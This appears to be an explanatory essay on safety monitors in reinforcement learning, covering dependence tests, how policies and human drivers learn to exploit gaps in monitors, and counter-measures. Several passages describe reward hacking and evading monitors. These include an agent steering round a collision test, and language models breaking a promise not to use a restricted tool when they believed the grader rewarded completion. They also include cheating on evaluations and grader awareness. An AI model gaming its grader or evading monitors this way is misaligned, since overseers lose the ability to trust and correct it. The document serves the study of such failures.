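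Real errors are also unlikely to be random. If fog blinds its camera, the monitor may miss every unsafe proposal for several minutes. A car can be designed to stop when it detects such a fault, but a policy that has always relied on the monitor to brake may not have learned to stop. Dependence is therefore easier to accept if a separate controller can bring the machine to safety after the monitor fails.

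### Testing one dimension at a time

With a partial override, a policy can depend on the monitor for braking but not for steering. Switching off the whole monitor can't reveal this. Let I be the set of dimensions that the monitor controls, and let J(I) be the policy's result with all of those overrides available. The dependence on dimension i is

Dᵢ = J(I) − J(I without i).

To measure a policy's dependence on the monitor, the experimenter removes the monitor's authority over one dimension of control, leaves the rest in place and runs the policy again. The invented figures below show the share of safe runs for two policies whose monitor controls both braking and steering.

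| Overrides available | Policy X | Policy Y |
|---|---|---|
| Braking and steering | 95% | 95% |
| Braking only | 94% | 94% |
| Steering only | 40% | 93% |
| Neither | 38% | 35% |

Policy X depends on the monitor for braking, where removing the override lowers performance by 55 percentage points, but hardly at all for steering. Policy Y seems independent if the experimenter removes only one override, because the other can compensate, but it fails when both are removed. A thorough test therefore has to include combinations of overrides, and a monitor with n dimensions has 2ⁿ of them.

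When the experimenter discards part of the monitor's override, the monitor also has to recalculate the rest. For the obstacle jutting into the lane, the safety condition was a₁ − 2a₂ ≥ 10, and projection changed the proposal from (2° left, −1 m/s²) to (3.2° left, −3.4 m/s²). If the experimenter discards the monitor's braking without this recalculation, the car executes (3.2° left, −1 m/s²), which is unsafe because the monitor chose that steering to go with harder braking. The mismatch would cause the failure, but it would look like dependence on the monitor's braking. If the monitor recalculates with the braking fixed at 1 m/s², it steers 8° left and satisfies the condition.

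If the monitor controls only the brakes, there is just one override to remove, but the policy's steering may also depend on that override. In the overtaking example, the monitor braked so often that staying in lane was the better choice, and a policy that stayed in lane got only slightly less reward for proposing to accelerate than for proposing to brake. A policy that hadn't yet learned this small difference would hit the lorry if someone switched the monitor off. Retraining only the brake output might leave the policy stuck behind the lorry when it could safely overtake, because staying in lane was the better choice only when the monitor was braking.

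If the test shows that a policy depends on the monitor only for braking, the designer can fade out the steering override in a simulator and keep the braking override. This would leave a simpler monitor to verify but would remove protection against steering errors that the test didn't cover.

Hamilton, Pizarro Bejarano, Könighofer, Carr and their colleagues all applied or removed the whole monitor, so none of their experiments tested removing it from only some action dimensions. The speeding in the docking task suggests that the agents depended on the monitor to slow down, but that monitor replaced the thrust in every direction at once. A full test in 2D docking would need only four settings, with the monitor on or off in each of the two action dimensions.

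## How policies and drivers learn to exploit gaps in a monitor

A policy that doesn't depend on its monitor may still learn to exploit it, earning reward through behaviour that passes the monitor's test but defeats the test's purpose. Suppose a monitor brakes whenever it predicts a collision, but one dangerous way of driving doesn't trigger that prediction. If driving that way earns more reward than driving safely, training will tend to produce it.

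### Two conditions for gaming

Let T be the set of behaviours that pass the monitor's test, and P the set of behaviours that serve its purpose. The gap in the monitor is the part of T that lies outside P. If R is the reward, gaming pays when

max R over T outside P > max R over T inside P.

Exploitation requires a gap in the monitor and a higher reward inside the gap than outside it. The perfect filter described earlier has no safety gap, because every action it lets through is safe. A gap does little damage if everything in it earns less reward than good behaviour does. But designers usually add a monitor because they don't trust the reward to cover safety, so the reward and the monitor's purpose nearly always differ somewhere.

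A policy can learn to exploit a gap in the monitor without intending to and without representing the monitor at all. The learning algorithm tries variations in behavior and makes the ones that earn more reward more frequent. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a language model can cheat on programming tasks out of a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about how its reward is calculated.

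A gap can look harmless for a long time. Suppose a policy takes an unchecked route by chance once in 10,000 attempts, and each training update raises the odds of taking it by 1%. After 460 updates the policy still takes the route less than 1% of the time, so a safety test during the first few hundred updates would show almost no sign of the problem. After 930 updates, the policy takes the route more than half the time.

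A partial override is especially likely to leave a gap in the dimensions the policy keeps, because the monitor doesn't control them and may not check them. A monitor can also misjudge certain states, for example because they look unlike the data its designers used. And a policy can leave work to the monitor when doing that work itself would reduce its reward. If the monitor's braking doesn't reduce the reward, the policy can drive fast towards every obstacle and let the monitor stop the car. This may only be the dependence described earlier, since every executed action is safe, but it becomes gaming if it defeats another of the designer's goals, such as keeping emergency braking rare.

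### Three ways to cross a junction

Suppose a car is approaching a junction with crossing traffic. The monitor controls only the brakes and applies them when it predicts that the car's path will meet another vehicle's. The prediction depends on the steering, which the policy controls. The designer has added an intervention penalty p to training so that the policy will learn to brake for itself.

The policy has three options, with invented rewards. If the policy brakes, it earns 8, because slowing down early loses time. If it leaves the braking to the monitor, it earns 10 − p. If it steers so that the monitor's test doesn't fire, it earns 9.5, because the car loses a little time but never has to stop.

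| Set-up | Brakes by itself | Leaves braking to the monitor | Steers round the test | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 8 | 10 | 9.5 | Leave it to the monitor |
| p = 1 | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | Steer round the test |
| p = 3 | 8 | 7 | 9.5 | Steer round the test |
| p = 3, monitor also covers steering | 8 | 7 | At most 7 | Brake |
| p = 3, each crash costs 100 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | Brake |

The policy relies on the monitor when p is below 0.5 and steers around the monitor's test when p is above 0.5. The penalty therefore ends this reliance by leading the policy to exploit the gap in the monitor. With the original monitor, the policy never brakes by itself at any p, because steering around the test always earns 1.5 more than braking.

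The number of interventions also becomes misleading. Once p passes 0.5, the monitor stops intervening, as it would if the policy had learned to brake. Interventions almost disappeared in the 3D docking task, but Hamilton and colleagues counted speeding separately, so they could tell that the agents had slowed down.

If the monitor also covers steering, the evasive manoeuvre triggers an intervention and earns no more than 10 − p, so any p above 2 makes braking the best option. This assumes the monitor catches every such manoeuvre. If it catches only one in ten, and each one it catches is penalised by p, steering earns 9.5 − 0.1p on average, so p has to exceed 15. A penalty that large may also stop the policy from doing harmless things that occasionally trigger the monitor.

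The designer can instead penalize crashes. If steering around the test causes a crash 2% of the time, and each crash carries a penalty of C, this option has an expected reward of 9.5 − 0.02C, which is less than 8 when C is above 75. The intervention penalty still has to be above 2, or the policy will go back to leaving the braking to the monitor.

A charge just above 75 would be hard to learn from. At C = 80, steering round the test earns 7.9 on average, only 0.1 less than braking, but the crash charge per crossing has a standard deviation of 11.2. The policy would have to cross about 12,500 times, with around 250 crashes, before the standard error of the average fell to 0.1. At C = 200 the difference is 2.5, and the standard error falls to that size after about 125 crossings. Even at the higher charge, the training has to take place in a simulator.

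### The Road Runner agent

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, observed gaming of this kind in the Atari game Road Runner, in which a coyote chases the player's bird. They defined losing a life on the first level as a catastrophe. For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched the agent and blocked any action about to cause one. The researchers then trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over as the monitor. When it intervened, it replaced the agent's whole action, so any gap had to be in its decisions.

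The game's scoring rewarded dying because an agent that lost a life at the right moment repeated part of the first level, where it earned more points than on the unfamiliar second level.

The agent rarely died for about the first 16 million frames, but then its death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no monitor. The agent had started dying in a part of the screen that looked different from the rest, where the monitor presumably didn't detect the danger.

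The death rate had also spiked a few times earlier, but the agent's score had fallen during those spikes. The earlier spikes came from ordinary errors by the monitor, which the agent had no reason to repeat. A designer who can measure harm separately can watch for harm and reward rising together, which suggests gaming.

Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the monitor. With the retrained monitor, the average death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without any oversight. This was a large improvement, but the agent still died about once every 10,000 frames.

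The same method worked perfectly in Pong, where the researchers forbade the agent to move its paddle into a strip at the bottom of the screen. The monitor stopped even an agent that had already learned to enter the strip for rewards, because the rule was simple enough for the monitor to learn without leaving a gap.

### Language models and their graders

The Road Runner agent had to find the gap by trial and error. A language model can also use what it has read about the test. When developers train language models with reinforcement learning, a program called a grader often scores the output. Like a monitor, a grader applies a test that can differ from what the developers want, though it doesn't replace actions.

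A model that aims to satisfy its developers and one that aims to satisfy the grader behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, researchers at OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research changed what models believed about the grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes how they trained two copies of the same model on invented documents such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences.

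In the test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then couldn't complete its task without the tool. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, in about 300 runs per condition. Both versions come from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards completion | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
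|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, which the researchers call reward-seeking. Reward-seeking also tended to increase during training when they used harmless questions about coding style. The model's preference changed much less when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. Training therefore seems to have made the model more sensitive to the grader in particular.

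The researchers checked the method on models whose tendencies they already knew. One was a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preferred coding style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These results come from coding tasks and a few tests of honesty, and the o3 versions are not the model OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also can't rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority. But the documents described only what the grader rewarded, not how models behave, so the late version was not simply copying an example. A language model may therefore adapt to a monitor it has never trained with, if it has read a description of what the monitor checks.

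Released models also cheat on tests. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by the testing organisation METR, which detected cheating more often in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

### Drivers and attention reminders

Cars with partial automation have a monitor that checks the driver. The 2020 Tesla Model 3's monitor measured turning force on the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. If it detected too little force, the car displayed a reminder, then added warning sounds, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

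Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, lent this car for a month each to 14 people who had never used partial automation. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts. Cameras recorded where they looked and what they did with their hands. The table gives estimated alert rates and the number of lockouts.

| Week | Initial reminders only, per 1,000 miles | Escalated warnings per 1,000 miles | Lockouts |
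|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 | 2 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 | 1 |

Escalated warnings fell by 64%, but initial reminders rose by 26%, and drivers paid less attention around them. In the ten seconds before and after a reminder, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The shares of time spent looking away from the road and on activities unrelated to driving each rose by 9 points. Drivers who let go of the wheel after an alert also did so about a second sooner.

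In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), drivers learned how long they could do things other than drive before the warnings became unpleasant. The institute's president, David Harkey, comments that if a system trains people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, they will do exactly that.

About half the reminders came when the driver already had a hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor, so not every reminder was a sign of gaming. The sample was also small, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. Without a comparison group, Mueller and colleagues couldn't separate learning about the reminders from getting used to the car. They didn't measure attention over whole trips or the effect on crashes.

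In a similar trial, researchers lent 29 people a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups that used different versions of the software. According to IIHS, two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, whose cars had updated attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout. The researchers had recruited this group differently, so the comparison can't show whether the update helped.

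### Anti-lock brakes in Munich taxis

An anti-lock braking system (ABS) reduces the brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock, so that the driver can still steer. It controls only the braking, so the driver still chooses the speed and the distance to the car in front. Drivers who feel safer can therefore drive faster, follow more closely or pay less attention. This behavior, called risk compensation, resembles gaming in that the driver gains time or comfort but loses some of the safety the designer intended, even though the ABS still keeps the wheels from locking.

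In *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the idea by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without ABS. Random assignment matters because cautious drivers might otherwise be more likely to choose ABS. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. They identified six forms of compensation, including inattention that came from feeling safer.

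According to Evans (1998), in *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic*, the two groups had about the same overall crash rate but different kinds of crashes. The crashes that ABS apparently caused were less severe than those it prevented. Evans concludes that ABS probably reduced harm even in this study, so compensation didn't cancel the whole benefit.

Evans also compared crashes in five US states for seven General Motors models that gained ABS as standard equipment in 1992. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to hit the car in front but 30% more likely to be hit from behind, with standard errors of 8 and 14 points. The second result could occur without any change in the driver's behaviour, because a car that stops in a shorter distance leaves the car behind less room to stop. An unchanged total crash rate is therefore, by itself, weak evidence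 of risk compensation.

*An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* found that taxis with antilock brakes followed the vehicle in front at significantly shorter time gaps than taxis without them. It found no relationship between antilock brakes and speed, possibly because the traffic was too dense for drivers to choose their own speed.

Lack of knowledge may be another reason why ABS has disappointed. *A survey of the effectiveness of ABS in reducing accidents* (Broughton and Baughan, 2000) analysed questionnaires from about 21,000 British car owners. After adjusting for mileage, age and other differences, it found that drivers with ABS had about 3% fewer accidents, with a 90% confidence interval from 12% fewer to 7% more. Among men aged 55 or under, those with ABS had 16% fewer. Drivers with ABS who knew more about it reported fewer accidents, which suggests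 that some people didn't know how to use it. The survey relied on drivers' own reports, and only about a quarter of recipients returned a usable questionnaire.

### What carries over to policies

The driver studies show that a monitor can change aspects of behaviour it doesn't control, and that fewer serious interventions don't necessarily mean safer behaviour. Both can also happen with a learned policy, as in the junction example.

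But drivers are afraid of crashing, which limits how much of their extra safety they give up. A policy has no such limit unless its reward penalizes crashes. At the junction, a crash rate of 2% does not affect what the policy learns until the designer adds that penalty.

Drivers also keep learning for as long as they own the car, while many policies have fixed weights after training. A robot policy that trained without a particular monitor has had no chance to adapt to that monitor's gaps, although it may find one by accident. It can adapt if the company later retrains it on data from its use with the monitor. Training without the monitor offers less protection with language models, because they can learn about a monitor from documents.

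### Counter-measures and their limits

The most secure protection is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every value of the kept dimensions. If the car always approaches the junction slowly enough for braking alone to prevent a crash, the policy cannot learn a dangerous steering command. As before, the drawback is more cautious driving.

Without a monitor, a large penalty may not be enough to prevent harm. Saunders and colleagues also trained agents that were penalized for each catastrophe but no longer blocked from causing one. In Pong and Road Runner, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty was larger than the best score an agent achieved in a whole game.

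In Pong, the cause was forgetting. Once the agent avoided the forbidden strip, it rarely received the penalty, and further training gradually changed the part of the network that had learned to avoid the strip. The agent's probability of choosing a forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off learning and made the agent always choose its most probable action. Freezing a policy before use can therefore help, but it also preserves any ways of exploiting the monitor that the policy has already learned.

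Designers can also repair the monitor when they discover a gap, as the relabelling in Road Runner did. The difficulty is finding enough examples. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time to label one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the monitor needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the strip, ρ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same number of examples from that agent would have taken about 110 days. Gaps are therefore most expensive to find when the policy seldom enters them, which is also when the designer would most like to find them.

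Training a monitor on more varied data can help close its gaps. In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) trained a monitor on the behaviour of an agent that planned ahead and encountered a wider range of situations. With 1,000 labelled steps from a small island world, the monitor caught every bad action in a separate test. During training, the planning agent still entered the water 22 times, compared with 157 times for a standard agent with a monitor. Without a monitor, the planning agent entered the water 100 times and the standard agent 188 times, so part of the difference came from the agents themselves.

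The choice of learning algorithm can make gaming less likely. An algorithm that ignores overrides, such as Q-learning with the executed action stored, has no incentive to evade the monitor's test if it assigns a higher value to driving straight on. It would keep proposing to drive straight on, and the monitor would keep braking. The policy would depend heavily on the monitor, but its faults would be visible, as Q-learning's were in Simulation-Oversight.

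Mueller and colleagues suggest starting the reminders to drivers earlier, escalating them faster and considering how often a driver has already triggered them. They haven't tested these changes. Faster escalation would shorten the periods of inattention, but a driver could still learn the new timing if the system kept measuring force on the wheel instead of attention.

A designer can also check for gaming with a separate measure of harm that affects neither the reward nor the monitor's decisions. For the junction, this could be the distance to other vehicles in recorded drives. If the designer then trains the policy on this measure, the policy can learn to game it too. Højmark and colleagues warn of the same problem with language models, where training against bad behaviour may change only what the model believes is rewarded.

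Reading a language model's written reasoning can reveal some gaming, but models don't always write down what influences them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.
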